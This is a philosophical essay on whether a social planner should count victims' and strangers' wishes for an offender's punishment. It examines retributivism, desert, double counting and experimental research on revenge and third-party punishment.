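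Murder removes the person with the greatest claim to retribution. If the claim died with the victim, a killer would owe less than someone whose victim survived, which is absurd. One solution is to let heirs inherit the claim, as they would an unpaid loan, but they might want something the victim would have hated. Some opponents of the death penalty in the United States have signed a "Declaration of Life", in which they ask the state not to execute anyone who murders them. If the claim belongs to the victim, a planner should give this declaration more weight than an heir's wish to see the killer executed.

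Whether a dead victim's wish counts at all depends on whether the planner is adding up preferences or welfare.

Other victims want far more punishment than the wrong warrants. If the assault has a seriousness of 40, the offender was fully responsible and the victim wants him to suffer 100, the victim's claim covers only 40. The wrong supports the remaining 60 no more than it supports the sadist's wish. Hampton would also set a limit. She would not torture a torturer, because the offender has the same worth as the victim and a punishment that degraded him would repeat the error it was supposed to correct.

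The limit is on how much can be owed, and the victim may settle for less. If the victim of an assault is content with an apology and the cost of treating a broken tooth, the offender owes nothing more once he has provided both. The planner then has no reason to add a prison sentence on the victim's account, even if another victim of an identical assault would insist on one. This makes an offender's fate depend partly on whom he attacked. People already accept this kind of luck in civil law, where some victims sue and others don't, but many would find it harder to accept when prison is at stake.

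Victims sometimes direct their anger at people other than the offender. *What makes displaced revenge taste sweet* (2018) reports three studies in which people were more inclined to take revenge on another member of the offender's group if the group seemed to be a tight unit. If only the offender owes the victim something, the planner should leave out wishes for revenge on others, however badly the victim has suffered.

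### Relatives and sympathisers

A murdered man's daughter can want the murderer punished on her own behalf and on her father's. The murderer injured her too by killing her father, so she may have a claim of her own. Speaking for her father gives her authority over his claim but doesn't create another one, so his claim would be no larger if he had six children instead of one.

The same reasoning applies to people who sympathise from a distance. Suppose a million newspaper readers want the assault victim to get what the offender owes. They all support one claim, and adding their wishes to the sum would count it a million times over, which is the kind of double counting Ng objected to. This is a possible answer to the worry that strangers' wishes will outweigh everything else in a notorious case.

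The question about mercy distinguishes these sympathisers from the stranger, because the sympathisers should be willing to let the matter drop if the victim waives the claim.

Some crimes blur the distinction between victims and strangers. If a gang beats a black man because he is black, its members treat every black person as inferior. By Hampton's reasoning, black people in other cities who read about the attack have a personal stake in the punishment, and there may be millions of them. A plain sum puts no limit on their combined claims. One could argue that they all have an interest in a single public repudiation, which need not become harsher as more people hear about it, but the planner would then have to add a limit.

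### Why recognition should hurt

Ann wanted a correction from the newspaper, and she would have been satisfied even if the editor had printed it cheerfully. If the victim of the assault also wants recognition, it is not obvious why anyone has to suffer. A court could declare that the offender had no right to do what he did, and then release him. Feinberg himself imagined a public ritual, with music and drama, that would condemn a criminal so solemnly that nobody could doubt the condemnation was sincere.

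The usual reply is that words alone mean little. The Roman author Aulus Gellius tells of a rich man, Lucius Veratius, who amused himself by slapping free men in the face. A slave followed him with a purse and paid each victim the 25 coins the law prescribed. The payment settled his legal debt but only added to the insult. A response could show that he was not allowed to treat people like this only if it took away something he minded losing.

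That is a good argument for making the offender bear some hardship, but nobody has to impose the hardship in order to make him suffer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hardship counts as punishment only if the punisher intends it, not if it is a side effect of something else. An offender who works evenings for two years to repay his victim has a hard time, but the victim may want only the repayment and the effort behind it. *Criminal Justice and Legal Reparations as an Alternative to Punishment* (2001) defends legal reparations as a response to crime in place of punishment.

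Hampton answered that the offender had claimed a kind of mastery, and that only defeating him could refute that claim. But arrest and conviction are already defeats, and so is having to sit in a courtroom while the victim describes what he did. In her 1992 article, Hampton allowed that a response could vindicate the victim, and so count as retribution, without being a punishment. Hanna doubts that theories combining retribution with expression can justify hard treatment at all.

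Martha Nussbaum is more suspicious of the wish for payback. In *Anger and Forgiveness*, she argues that people who want it often imagine that the offender's pain will somehow undo the injury, which it can't. Others care about their rank relative to the offender. Lowering his rank does achieve something for them, but Nussbaum thinks it is a mistake to care so much about rank. Hampton could reply that the victim she describes wants to be the offender's equal, not his superior. Even so, this requires defeating the offender's claim to be superior, and his welfare needs to fall only if nothing else will defeat that claim.

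A planner can use this to sort victims' wishes. If a victim wants the offender to suffer because that is how their society shows it takes a wrong seriously, the suffering is a means to recognition, and the wish is not anti-altruistic. As with the neighbour and the street lights, the planner can look for a gentler way to provide that recognition.

Another victim might refuse every substitute for the offender's pain, even a sincere apology that was very hard for the offender to make. For this victim, the pain may itself be the recognition, as raising a glass is the toast. But Feinberg called punishment a conventional device, and people can change their conventions. If the victim would still want the pain when everyone had come to express condemnation in some other way, it is hard to see how standing explains the wish. Armstrong's exception for victims is then no easier to defend than an exception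 for the stranger.

### What leaves victims satisfied

Experiments can help show whether many victims would accept a substitute. The psychologist Mario Gollwitzer and his collaborators have compared two explanations of why revenge satisfies people. One is that victims want the offender to suffer as they did, in which case suffering caused by bad luck should satisfy them as much as revenge. The other is that victims want the offender to understand why the suffering happened.

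In a laboratory experiment reported in *What makes revenge satisfactory*, Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009) varied whether the offender suffered through the participant's revenge or by chance, and whether he showed that he understood why. They then measured how readily aggressive words came to participants' minds compared with other words, as a sign of whether participants still had an unmet goal. Participants seemed closest to having achieved that goal when they had chosen revenge and the offender signalled that he understood the reason for it.

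Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt (2011), in *What gives victims satisfaction when they seek revenge?*, tested the same two explanations on students who believed that a fellow student had treated them unfairly. Their first study gave mixed results, but overall they too found that victims were more satisfied when the offender understood. Later research by Friederike Funk, Victoria McGeer and Gollwitzer, described in PsyPost's *Victims want to change not just punish offenders*, suggests that victims want more than understanding. They found punishment satisfying if it changed the offender's attitude.

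These studies measured satisfaction after the event. *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!* (Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein, 2020) tested what victims would give up to make the offender understand. Participants worked in pairs for equal pay, and one member of each pair divided 50 tedious tasks between the two. The divider could choose only between very unfair splits, such as 10 tasks and 40, but the partner didn't know that. The partner then learned that the divider was due a $1 bonus and could, at no cost, leave it alone, cut it by 50 cents or cut it by 90 cents.

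Only the 50-cent cut ever came with a message, and the message varied between groups of about 200 people:

| Message with the 50-cent cut | Share choosing that cut |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| The bonus has been reduced | 26% |
| It has been reduced because you were unfair | 41% |
| Your partner reduced it because you were unfair | 34% |

Adding a reason made people much more likely to choose the milder cut, and most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have chosen the harsher one. Just telling the offender about the loss made no clear difference. Molnar and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that people want offenders to suffer for its own sake.

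That conclusion may be a little too generous to victims. When no message was available, 63 percent still cut the bonus of an offender who would never find out, so they were not seeking the offender's recognition. Molnar and colleagues attribute this to a wish to even up the payoffs, which is possible. In that experiment, participants could not explain their grievance without also taking money. In a separate hypothetical study, 194 people could combine any message with any cut. Of these, 87 percent reduced the bonus, and only three people sent an explanation while leaving it intact. The average cut across the whole sample was 76 cents. Many victims will accept less punishment in return for being understood, but these results don't show that they would give up punishment entirely.

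Hechler, Funk and Kessler (2023), in *Not revenge, but change is sweet*, come closer to testing that. In three studies with 824 participants, they separately varied whether the offender was punished and whether he changed his attitude and behaviour. Victims felt more strongly that justice had been done when the offender changed, whether or not he was punished. Punishment on its own gave victims a greater sense of power in one study but not in another that tested for it. If these results hold for serious crimes, a planner could often give victims what they want by reforming the offender.

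### Punishers who felt worse

People also seem to misjudge what punishing will do for them. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008), in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge*, had students play an investment game with three computer-controlled players they believed were real. One urged everyone to cooperate, then stopped contributing and ended up with $5.59, while the students averaged $2.51. Of the 15 students who could then pay to reduce this free rider's earnings, 14 did.

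The punishers' mood averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 among students who never had the chance to punish. Students who only imagined punishing predicted a mood of 4.5. Ten minutes later, the punishers were still thinking about the free rider more than the others were, which seemed to explain part of their bad mood.

In a second study, 98 students read about the game and predicted how they would feel. They expected punishment to raise their mood from 2.4 to 4.3 and to help them stop thinking about the free rider. A third study, with 75 students, replicated the original result and added a group who watched another player punish the free rider. The watchers' mood averaged 4.3, better than the punishers' 3.7 but no better than the 4.6 of students who saw no punishment.

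The groups had only around 15 people each. The penalty was also anonymous and the free rider never responded, so the punishers had no sign that she understood or regretted anything. That may be why revenge disappointed them, which would fit what Gollwitzer and his collaborators found.

Later experiments with a different method complicate the result but don't overturn it. In *Sweet Revenge Feels Less Bitter* (2021), Andreas Eder and colleagues indirectly measured participants' feelings immediately after they had blasted someone with noise. Participants who wanted revenge reacted more positively after punishing a person who had provoked them than after punishing someone who hadn't. But a second experiment found that punishing either person felt worse than punishing nobody. Revenge seems to have made hurting someone less unpleasant, rather than pleasant.

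None of this refutes the victim's claim, since a creditor who has a miserable day in court can still have a right to the money. In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?* also reports research in which people punished a wrongdoer whether or not they expected to feel better. But a planner who, like Ng, counts only the relief people feel might find that granting the victim's wish makes the victim worse off.

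Insults over bonuses and investment games are very different from assault, and the evidence from real crimes is more limited. *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, a review of research on crime victims, found three studies of whether victims feel less vengeful when offenders receive harsher sentences. Two found this association, but in one it disappeared after controlling for symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The third found no effect several years after the trial.

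Victims also differ about what could replace punishment. In interviews with 40 victims for *Talking punishment* (2023), some saw communicating with the offender as an alternative to punishing him, while others thought the two were unrelated. *The Psychological Impact of Restorative Justice Practices on Victims of Crimes*, a review of programmes that bring victims and offenders together, reports that most studies found victims felt less anger, fear and distress afterwards. But victims usually choose whether to take part, so those who do may be the most willing to accept something other than punishment.

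Victims and strangers may want much the same thing from punishment. In *A Painful Message*, Aharoni, Simpson and colleagues (2022) gave 514 American adults summaries of a theft or an armed robbery, and varied whether the offender had suffered from his sentence and whether he understood that he had done wrong. Participants were more satisfied, and wanted less further punishment, if he had either suffered or understood, and having both added nothing more. Understanding could therefore replace suffering, as Hampton's theory would lead one to hope, but the reverse was also true. The results were much the same whether participants imagined themselves as the victim or as an uninvolved third party. If real victims and strangers are this alike, a planner who counts only the victim's wish will have to justify doing so by who has the claim, rather than by what each wants.

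## Punishment as justice in itself

The stranger who reads about the assault thinks the offender deserves to suffer for what he did, and that this is reason enough to make him suffer, even though the stranger doesn't claim to be owed anything. Philosophers call this view retributivism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retributivists share three principles: people who culpably commit serious wrongs deserve punishment in proportion to the wrong; it is right or good to give them that punishment even if nothing else comes of it; and no one may punish people who don't deserve it, or punish anyone more than they deserve.

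The legal philosopher Michael Moore is probably the best-known living defender of the view. In the encyclopedia article *Retributivism*, he writes that the state has a duty to punish the guilty even if all their victims want mercy. Retributivists can be glad when punishment prevents crime or makes victims feel better, but they think it would be justified without either effect. Moore doesn't think the duty to punish outweighs everything else. He accepts, for example, that the state may do more good by leaving a minor wrong unpunished.

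### Kant's last murderer

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant imagined an island people who agree to dissolve their society and scatter around the world. He wrote that they must execute the last murderer in their prison before they leave.

There will soon be no society for the execution to protect. To remove any other practical reason for it, suppose the islanders could leave the murderer behind with enough food, no ship will ever visit, and nobody elsewhere will hear of him. Suppose also that his victim forgave him before dying. The neighbour's and the victim's reasons for punishing him are now gone, but the stranger's reason is as strong as before.

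Kant thought that only death could match murder, because even the most miserable life differs in kind from death. He also insisted that the executioners must not mistreat the condemned man in ways that degrade his humanity. But Moore points out that retributivists can believe nobody deserves to die at the hands of the state. Someone who opposes execution can ask instead whether the islanders should leave the murderer a comfortable house or a bare cell.

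Kant's example is a less pure case of punishment for its own sake than it looks, because he thought that islanders who let the murderer live would share in his guilt. Executing him spares them that guilt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar modern theory by the legal philosopher Leora Dahan Katz. In her view, people who carry on a relationship with a wrongdoer as if nothing had happened acquiesce in the wrong. Their failure is a milder form of that of a bystander who watches someone drown.

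On this theory, citizens who want the offender punished are partly concerned with their own conduct. Chang's version of Dworkin's rule might count that concern, since it counts people's convictions about how to live their own lives. But the theory covers only people with some connection to the offender, and a newspaper reader in another country may have none. It also leaves open when dissociating oneself from an assault requires imprisoning the offender rather than condemning him or refusing to deal with him.

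### Moore's argument from cases

Moore treats Kant's island as evidence. If we judge that the islanders should punish the murderer, we need a principle that explains our judgement, and deterrence can't explain it. Rawls argued for his principles of distributive justice in much the same way, by showing that they fit our considered judgements about particular cases.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more modern example. An illness has left a convicted rapist too weak to attack anyone again, and he has enough money that he will never need to steal. The judge could send him to live on a tropical island of his choice, as long as he regularly visits a prison to be filmed in prison clothes. The public would think he was serving his sentence. In Bentham's terms, the punishment would be apparent but not real, and many people think this would be unjust.

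Moore's argument requires these judgements to be reliable as well as common. Friedrich Nietzsche thought they came from *ressentiment*, which Moore describes as a mixture of fear, envy, cruelty and other unattractive emotions. One example comes from *Retribution*, a chapter on criminal justice reform, which mentions an execution in Arizona that took over two hours and seemed to cause the man considerable pain. One citizen said the man had deserved to take longer to die. Kant's ban on mistreatment would rule out that wish, but the citizen expressed it in terms of what the man deserved.

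Moore replies by imagining himself as the offender. He hopes that if he had committed a horrible crime, he would feel "guilty unto death" and would welcome punishment. He thinks it would be condescending to judge other offenders by a lower standard.

Moore's appeal to guilt suggests another way to tell the stranger from the sadist. A sincere retributivist should accept the same sentence if he committed the same crime, while a sadist has no reason to. The appeal is weaker as an argument for punishing other people. People may fast or give away their savings out of guilt, but that doesn't entitle anyone else to starve them or take their money. Someone who has never committed a terrible crime may also be a poor judge of how it feels to live with one. Even if the guilt is appropriate, Moore still has to explain why it isn't enough without punishment.

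Another legal philosopher, Mitchell Berman, points out that Moore's view could mean either that it is good for wrongdoers to suffer for what they did, with punishment only a way to bring this about, or that the punishment itself is good. Suppose the islanders leave the murderer behind, and he then falls from a cliff and suffers exactly as much as he deserved. Someone who only wants him to suffer might be satisfied, but someone who wants him punished would regard the fall as an ordinary accident. A planner should ask the stranger which of these they want, because a person who wants the community to respond to the crime may accept a different response, while a person who wants the pain will not.

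### Punishment as respect for the offender

G.W.F. Hegel wrote in 1821 that punishment is a right of the offender. The American philosopher Herbert Morris defended a similar claim in 1968. According to the class notes in Pomona College's *The Right to Punishment*, he compared a society that controls crime by punishing people for choosing to do wrong with one that gives them therapy, as if their crimes were symptoms. Morris thought that treating people as persons means respecting their choices, which punishment does and therapy does not. He concluded that people have a right to punishment.

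Someone who wants the man punished for this reason need not bear him ill will. They might want the same for a friend, and might be offended on the friend's behalf if a doctor explained away all the friend's decisions. Therapy isn't necessarily gentler either, since a sentence ends, but doctors could keep treating the man until they were satisfied with him.

However, the offender almost certainly doesn't want this right honoured. People can usually waive their rights, as a victim can waive a claim to punishment. But according to Pomona College's notes, Morris derived the right to punishment from a general right to be treated as a person, which he thought nobody could give up. If the offender can't give up the right to punishment either, and would pay to avoid being punished, the right looks more like a debt.

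Morris's comparison also leaves out other ways of holding people responsible. A court could tell the man that he did wrong, make him listen to the victim and order him to pay for the damage. Respect for his choices is a good reason to hold him to account, but a weaker reason to want him to end up worse off.

Morris also argued from fairness. Everyone benefits when people restrain themselves, and everyone has to share the burden. A criminal keeps the benefit but drops the burden, which gives him an unfair advantage over everyone who obeyed the law. Punishment takes that advantage away. If Morris is right, the stranger has a personal stake after all, and even a planner who follows Dworkin might count the stranger's wish.

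But most people have no desire to assault anyone, so they give up nothing by restraining themselves, and the attacker has gained nothing that they wanted. Fraud often brings a much larger advantage than violence, yet most people think violence deserves more punishment. When the court takes away the man's advantage, the stranger doesn't receive it, so the stranger is in the same position as an egalitarian who would take from the rich for nobody's benefit.

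### Reasons to leave the wish out

A planner who isn't persuaded by any of this could argue for excluding the stranger's wish as follows:

1. Satisfying the wish benefits no one.
2. Counting it makes one person's suffering depend on other people's opinions.
3. Its total weight grows with the number of people who hold it.
4. People can have the same wish about acts that have no victim, such as heresy.

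Retributivists have an answer to each of these.

On Kant's island, the execution leaves one man worse off and nobody better off, unless getting what one wants is itself a benefit. Retributivists defend it as good in itself, not as a benefit to anyone. Moore argues that every moral theory has to treat something as good in itself, as utilitarians do with happiness. A planner who insists that only benefits can count has assumed what retributivists deny. But retributivists can't prove their view just by calling punishment justice. Rosebury, in *The Intrinsic Good of Justice*, argues that people agree on only a small part of what "justice" means. If we define it to include deserved punishment, we still have to ask whether a just punishment might be morally wrong.

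Retributivists should share the complaint that punishment would depend on other people's opinions. If two men commit identical assaults, they deserve the same sentence, even if one is charming and the public detests the other. So the complaint is an objection to adding up wishes for punishment, not to the belief that offenders deserve it. It would also apply to adding up much kinder wishes, since how soon help reaches earthquake survivors can depend on how many people abroad care about them.

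Suppose each year in prison lowers the offender's utility by 50 units and raises each stranger's by 0.001. The gains of 50,000 strangers would balance his loss. With more strangers than that, every extra year increases total utility, so the planner would never release him.

That assumes that the strangers always want more punishment. Retributivists want it to be proportionate. Suppose instead that each stranger thinks the man deserves five years, and loses 0.001 for every year that the sentence falls short of five or goes beyond it. The sentence with the highest total is then:

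| Number of strangers | If they always want more | If they want exactly five years |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | None | None |
| 60,000 | No limit | Five years |
| 1,000,000 | No limit | Five years |

So a crowd of sincere retributivists, no matter how large, would not raise the sentence above what they think the offender deserves. Experiments could test how many people would want punishment to go on forever. But a retributivist should find it absurd that the number of people who hear about a case still determines whether the offender gets five years or nothing.

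As for heresy, an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Retributive Justice* notes that illiberal people and groups can be retributivists too, but disagree with liberals about which wrongs call for punishment. Retributivists can't easily exclude such cases by saying that only harmful acts deserve punishment, because they want justice done even when it prevents no harm.

Still, they can say that wrongs do deserve punishment and that the mistake is thinking heresy is wrong. The same mistake can lead people to punish for deterrence. An inquisitor who burns one heretic to frighten others has a purely instrumental wish, but few planners would want to count it. Counting only wishes to punish acts that have victims wouldn't solve the problem. That rule would exclude the wish to punish a drunk driver who gets home safely, and a believer may reply that heresy wrongs God. Planners therefore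 need some view about which acts are wrong, whichever motives for punishment they count.

### Concern for prisoners, hens and wilderness

Apart from the point about heresy, the planner's argument doesn't depend on crime, or even on anyone wanting others to suffer. Suppose a million people who will never visit a remote valley want it to stay wild, and a mining company wants to dig it up. Preserving the valley benefits the million only by giving them what they want. The miners' jobs depend on what these outsiders think about the valley, and the more outsiders there are, the less the miners' interests matter.

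A planner who excluded the stranger's wish because of those features alone would also have to exclude this one, along with what people want for political prisoners abroad, for animals and for people who haven't been born yet. Armstrong had a similar worry about deleting every preference about other people.

The planner can reply that a political prisoner has preferences too. If the sum already includes his wish to go free, adding his supporters' wishes would count his interests more than once, as Ng complained. But this reply works only for those whose interests are in the sum. A planner who adds up the preferences of one country's citizens leaves out a prisoner in another country. If the planner counts only human preferences, the suffering of 10,000 caged hens matters only because some humans care about it.

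It might be better to include the foreign prisoner, the hens and future people directly. The planner would then not need to count other people's concern for them. This also seems to protect them better, because their fate would no longer depend on their popularity.

The valley is a harder case. Suppose nothing living there can suffer or enjoy itself, so there is no welfare to count. If the planner protects the valley because people care about it, the planner has counted a preference about something that benefits nobody. If the reason is that wilderness is valuable in itself, the planner accepts that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone, which is what the stranger believes about justice. The only other option is to say that the valley doesn't matter. Some utilitarians would accept this, but many people who object to the stranger's wish would not.

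The stranger's wish may even have the same source as kinder wishes. Dahan Katz (2023), in *The Dogma of Opposing Welfare and Retribution*, argues that believing in everyone's equal worth gives people reason both to promote others' welfare and to care about past attacks on them. Dahan Katz thinks that responding to an assault only by trying to prevent future ones, for example by improving the street lighting, fails to take the assault itself seriously, because such measures were worth taking anyway.

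### Whether it matters that the concern is negative

The planner could try to separate these cases by asking whether each person wants someone else to fare well or badly. A campaigner for a political prisoner puts a positive weight on the prisoner's welfare, whereas the stranger puts a negative weight on the offender's.

Positive concern can also hurt people, since the miners lose their jobs if the valley stays wild. But the people who want to save the valley don't want the miners to be out of work. If the company finds the same ore somewhere else, both sides can have everything they want. The stranger and the offender can't both be satisfied, because the stranger wants the offender to be worse off. That seems a good reason to treat the two kinds of concern differently, at least for a planner who hopes to do well by everyone.

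A rule that excludes only negative weights would still let some unequal treatment through. Suppose a hospital can treat only one of two patients, and the treatment would give 10 units of welfare to an innocent man or 20 to a convict. Each citizen puts a weight of 0.5 on the innocent man's welfare and 0.1 on the convict's. For each citizen, treating the innocent man therefore adds 5 to the total, and treating the convict adds 2. With four citizens, the totals are:

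Innocent man treated: 10 + (4 × 5) = 30

Convict treated: 20 + (4 × 2) = 28

The innocent man gets the treatment, although the convict would have gained twice as much. The rule excludes nothing here, since no one wants the convict to suffer. Dworkin would exclude these preferences, since the convict does worse only because people care less about him. The result would be the same if the citizens cared less about him because of his race.

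It can also be hard to say whether a weight is negative. Suppose a dictator retires to a palace he built with stolen money, and people want him out of it even if nobody else will ever live there. They want him to be worse off than he is now, but they may only want him to be no better off than if he had never stolen. The planner has to choose which of these two lives to use as the baseline, and people who disagree about punishment are likely to disagree about that too.

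Once someone has committed a crime, retributivists prefer the outcome in which he is worse off. They might deny that this puts a negative weight on him, since they would rather the crime had never happened and may wish him well in every other way. A planner who excludes their preference because it is negative assumes that one person's loss can never make an outcome better in itself. Retributivists think it sometimes can, and the planner can't show that they are wrong just by pointing out that their preference is negative.

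### A moral judgement or a preference

If the stranger became convinced that nobody ever deserves to suffer, their wish to see the man punished should disappear. A taste for bananas doesn't depend on a belief in this way, and neither does a sadist's enjoyment of pain. The stranger seems to want the punishment because of a moral judgement.

If so, it is a mistake to add the wish to the sum. Suppose 10,000 people want to close a bridge because they think it is about to collapse. A sensible planner would send an engineer rather than weigh their wishes against the drivers' convenience. If the bridge is sound, their belief is no reason to close it, though their fear may be a reason to reassure them. If it is about to fall, the planner should close it even if only one person has noticed. Similarly, whether the man deserves to suffer doesn't depend on how many people think he does.

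Philosophers since Plato have argued that majority opinion can't settle some questions. Scanlon (2025), in *Morality and Responsibility*, retells a scene from the *Gorgias* in which Polus tells Socrates that people in the assembly would laugh at his views. Socrates replies that a vote can't settle the kind of question they are discussing. Scanlon thinks disagreement still matters, because other people may have good reasons that should change one's mind.

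Retributivists should agree that adding up wishes is a mistake. Moore explicitly denies that punishment is justified because it satisfies a widespread preference for it. Kaplow and Shavell would count that preference as a taste, so their approach does not provide the justification retributivists seek.

The difference is clearest if everyone on Kant's island has forgiven the murderer and would rather sail without executing him. The murderer wants to live too, so everyone prefers to spare him, and the Pareto principle ranks that outcome higher. Kant and Moore would still punish him. Harsanyi's theorem excludes values that don't enter through anyone's utility, so a planner who believes in desert would have to give up one of its premises, most likely the Pareto principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on desert, some philosophers do include desert in their ranking of outcomes,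 because they think it is better for welfare to go to people who deserve it.

A planner who isn't sure about desert could treat it as a case of moral uncertainty. Suppose a punishment costs the offender 50, and would be worth 80 as justice if the retributivists are right. If the probability that they are right is p, the expected value of punishing him is:

(p × 80) − 50

The planner should punish him only if p is above 0.625. The number of strangers doesn't affect this threshold. Their opinions might count as evidence and raise p, but people who grew up in the same culture don't form their opinions independently, so a million of them provide less evidence than a million independent opinions would.

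The result depends heavily on the figure of 80, which seems very hard to measure. If it were 800, the planner would punish at any probability above about 6 percent. It might also be much less than 80. Douglas Husak, himself a retributivist, observes that few retributivists seem keen to increase rates of punishment, and one explanation he considers is that deserved punishment has very little value.

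The formula also treats punishing someone who doesn't deserve it as no worse than an equally large failure to punish someone who does. Courts don't weigh these errors equally when they decide guilt, since they require proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant committed the crime. One could demand similar confidence that committing a crime can make someone deserve to suffer.

If the planner treats the stranger's wish as a judgement and leaves it out of the sum, the wishes of people who care about hens and wilderness should be left out too, because they are also judgements. Those people would then have to persuade the planner that hens or wilderness matter. That seems right, but the planner then has to settle a good deal of moral philosophy before adding anything up. Governments often leave such questions to voters. A vote lets people who disagree decide together what to do, and lets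 the losers try again, though it doesn't make the winners right.

### The case against desert

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called retribution a mysterious piece of "moral alchemy", because it seems to combine two evils, wickedness and suffering, and turn them into a good. The philosopher Victor Tadros calls retribution barbaric, and says that few claims need more defence than the claim that other people's suffering is valuable. But he argues that offenders owe duties to their victims, and that these duties can justify punishing offenders to deter further crimes.

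Scanlon used to reject appeals to desert altogether. He found it repellent to think that something about a person could make it good that they suffer a loss. He now thinks he rejected desert too quickly, because some responses, such as certain forms of blame, can be appropriate simply because of what someone has done. But he still holds that nobody's loss is good in itself. On this view, the stranger could be right to condemn the man who committed the assault but wrong to want his suffering for its own sake.

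Scanlon's objection doesn't depend on whether people have free will. He suspects that factors outside people's control ultimately cause everything they think and do, and that people lack free will in that sense, but he thinks they can still be morally responsible. Derk Pereboom is one of several philosophers who disagree, arguing that people lack the kind of freedom they would need to deserve punishment. On this view, if the man's character and circumstances led him to attack his victim, and earlier causes produced both, he no more deserves to suffer than a falling tree does. Society might still have to lock him up to protect other people, but should do so with pity.

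Derek Parfit also rejected the kind of desert that requires free will. According to The New York Review of Books, he took it to be an objective truth that "no one could ever deserve to suffer". He and the stranger would therefore both see their disagreement as one about facts rather than preferences. But Smilansky (2016), in *Parfit on Free Will, Desert, and the Fairness of Punishment*, argues that Parfit was inconsistent, because he also thought that punishment could be fair. If Smilansky is right, giving up desert may also mean giving up the idea that the guilty have less reason than the innocent to complain when the state locks them up.

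Other critics accept that wrongdoers may deserve punishment but doubt that this justifies the state in punishing them. Kelly (2012), in *Desert and Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argues that judgements about what individuals morally deserve should not guide criminal sanctions, and that desert is doubtful when disadvantaged groups face unequal prospects. David Dolinko imagines a father who leaves nearly everything to a worthless son and almost nothing to a loving one. The loving son deserves more, but this doesn't entitle anyone to take his brother's money. Similarly, an offender may deserve to suffer without anyone having the right to make him suffer. Retributivists can reply that the brother has done nothing to lose his right to the money, whereas someone who commits a crime loses the right not to be punished.

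### What retributivists say about suffering

Many philosophers respond to Pereboom by arguing that people can deserve punishment even if earlier causes shaped their choices. The man who committed the assault could weigh reasons for and against it and act on them, which a tree can't do. This ability seems to make it reasonable to blame him and demand an explanation, but it less obviously justifies hurting him for no further purpose.

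Dahan Katz has two main answers to the charge that retributivists value suffering. One is that many retributivists don't think suffering is good. They think the state has a duty to punish, much as a debtor has a duty to pay even though paying makes the debtor poorer. This answer avoids Hart's objection, but it doesn't help a planner rank outcomes, because it doesn't imply that the outcome with the punishment is better. The duty would be a rule for courts to follow rather than a value to include in the social objective.

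The other answer is that the value belongs to the wrong and the punishment taken together, not to the suffering alone. This explains why retributivists don't hope for more crimes to punish. But the planner compares two outcomes in which the assault has already happened, and the difference is whether the man suffers for it. Critics can still ask why his suffering makes things better.

Guilt may be a better example for retributivists. Suppose the man who committed the assault thinks nothing of it, then one day understands what he did and is miserable. Many people who see no value in prison for its own sake would think this a change for the better, and not only because he is less likely to do it again. The philosopher Randolph Clarke has argued that wrongdoers deserve to feel guilty. Even a good friend of the man might want him to feel guilty, which suggests that this wish is not a form of ill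 will.

Critics can reply that the value lies in the wrongdoer's understanding of what he did, and that he feels pain only because a decent person can't understand such a thing calmly. Even if the pain is good in itself, it may not justify a prison sentence. The legal philosopher Alec Walen, who defends punishment on other grounds, argues that it is not well designed to make people feel guilty.

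## Experiments on why people punish

We know why the four people want the assault punished because we invented them. A planner has to infer real people's motives from evidence, and a decision to punish is weak evidence on its own. A shop owner who spends $50 to get a shoplifter fined may want to deter other thieves, to make him answer to her for the theft because she thinks he owes her that, or to make him suffer because she thinks thieves should. She may even just dislike seeing other people do well.

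Many economists have studied punishment in games where players meet only once. People who pay to punish in such a game may still be trying to deter unfairness. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, point out that a player who learns that someone punished him for being unfair may treat other people better outside the laboratory. Brain scans are also inconclusive. Regions associated with reward are active when people punish, but they also respond when people expect a benefit much later, and sometimes when something unpleasant happens.

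### Punishment the offender never discovers

Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr tried to rule out deterrence as a motive by keeping the punishment secret from the person punished. They recruited 111 men in Zurich, with an average age of 23, as punishers in a game for three players. The punisher and a bystander are investors who each start with 5 Swiss francs, which they can entrust to the third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiply the entrusted money by a number from 2 to 6. The trustee then returns nothing, a quarter or half of one investor's money, while a computer decides how much the other investor gets back. The punisher then receives another 5 francs and can spend any of it on reducing the trustee's payoff, paying 10 centimes for every 20 taken away.

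The punisher was a possible victim when the trustee decided how much to return to the punisher, and a third party, like the stranger, when the trustee decided how much to return to the bystander. In some games, the trustee would learn by letter whether the punisher had punished him. In others he would never find out, because he didn't know how much money he would have had without punishment. The punishers had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this. In some games the computer made both decisions, so the trustee had done nothing wrong even if an investor got nothing back.

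The experimenters could then compare how people treated trustees who returned nothing with how they treated trustees who returned half. Each motive predicts a different pattern:

| Motive | Trustee will find out | Trustee will never find out | Computer decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | More punishment for returning nothing | No difference | No difference |
| Retribution | More punishment for returning nothing | More punishment for returning nothing | No difference |
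| Dislike of the trustee having more | More punishment for returning nothing | More punishment for returning nothing | More punishment when the investor gets nothing |

Suppose a punisher spends 3 francs to punish a trustee who returned nothing and will find out about the punishment. The punisher spends only 2 francs if the trustee won't find out, and half a franc if the trustee won't find out and the computer made the decision. The punisher is then paying 1 franc for the trustee to know. The difference between the two secret cases, 1.50 francs, is for retribution alone, and the remaining 0.50 has nothing to do with wrongdoing.

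(These figures are made up, but Crockett and colleagues measured the motives by the same subtractions.)

The results showed more than one motive. Punishers spent more when the trustee would find out, but even in secret they spent more on punishing trustees who had returned nothing than on punishing those who had returned half. They also punished more when the trustee had made the decision than when the computer had. Victims and third parties both followed this pattern, but the evidence for third parties was weaker, and the difference in their spending on secret punishment narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

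Victims spent more on secret retribution than third parties did, but both groups would pay about the same extra amount for the trustee to find out. So being wronged seems to strengthen the wish to make the offender lose something without strengthening the wish to send him a message. That fits the victim in the assault case, but some people in experiments also resemble the stranger and will spend their own money to punish.

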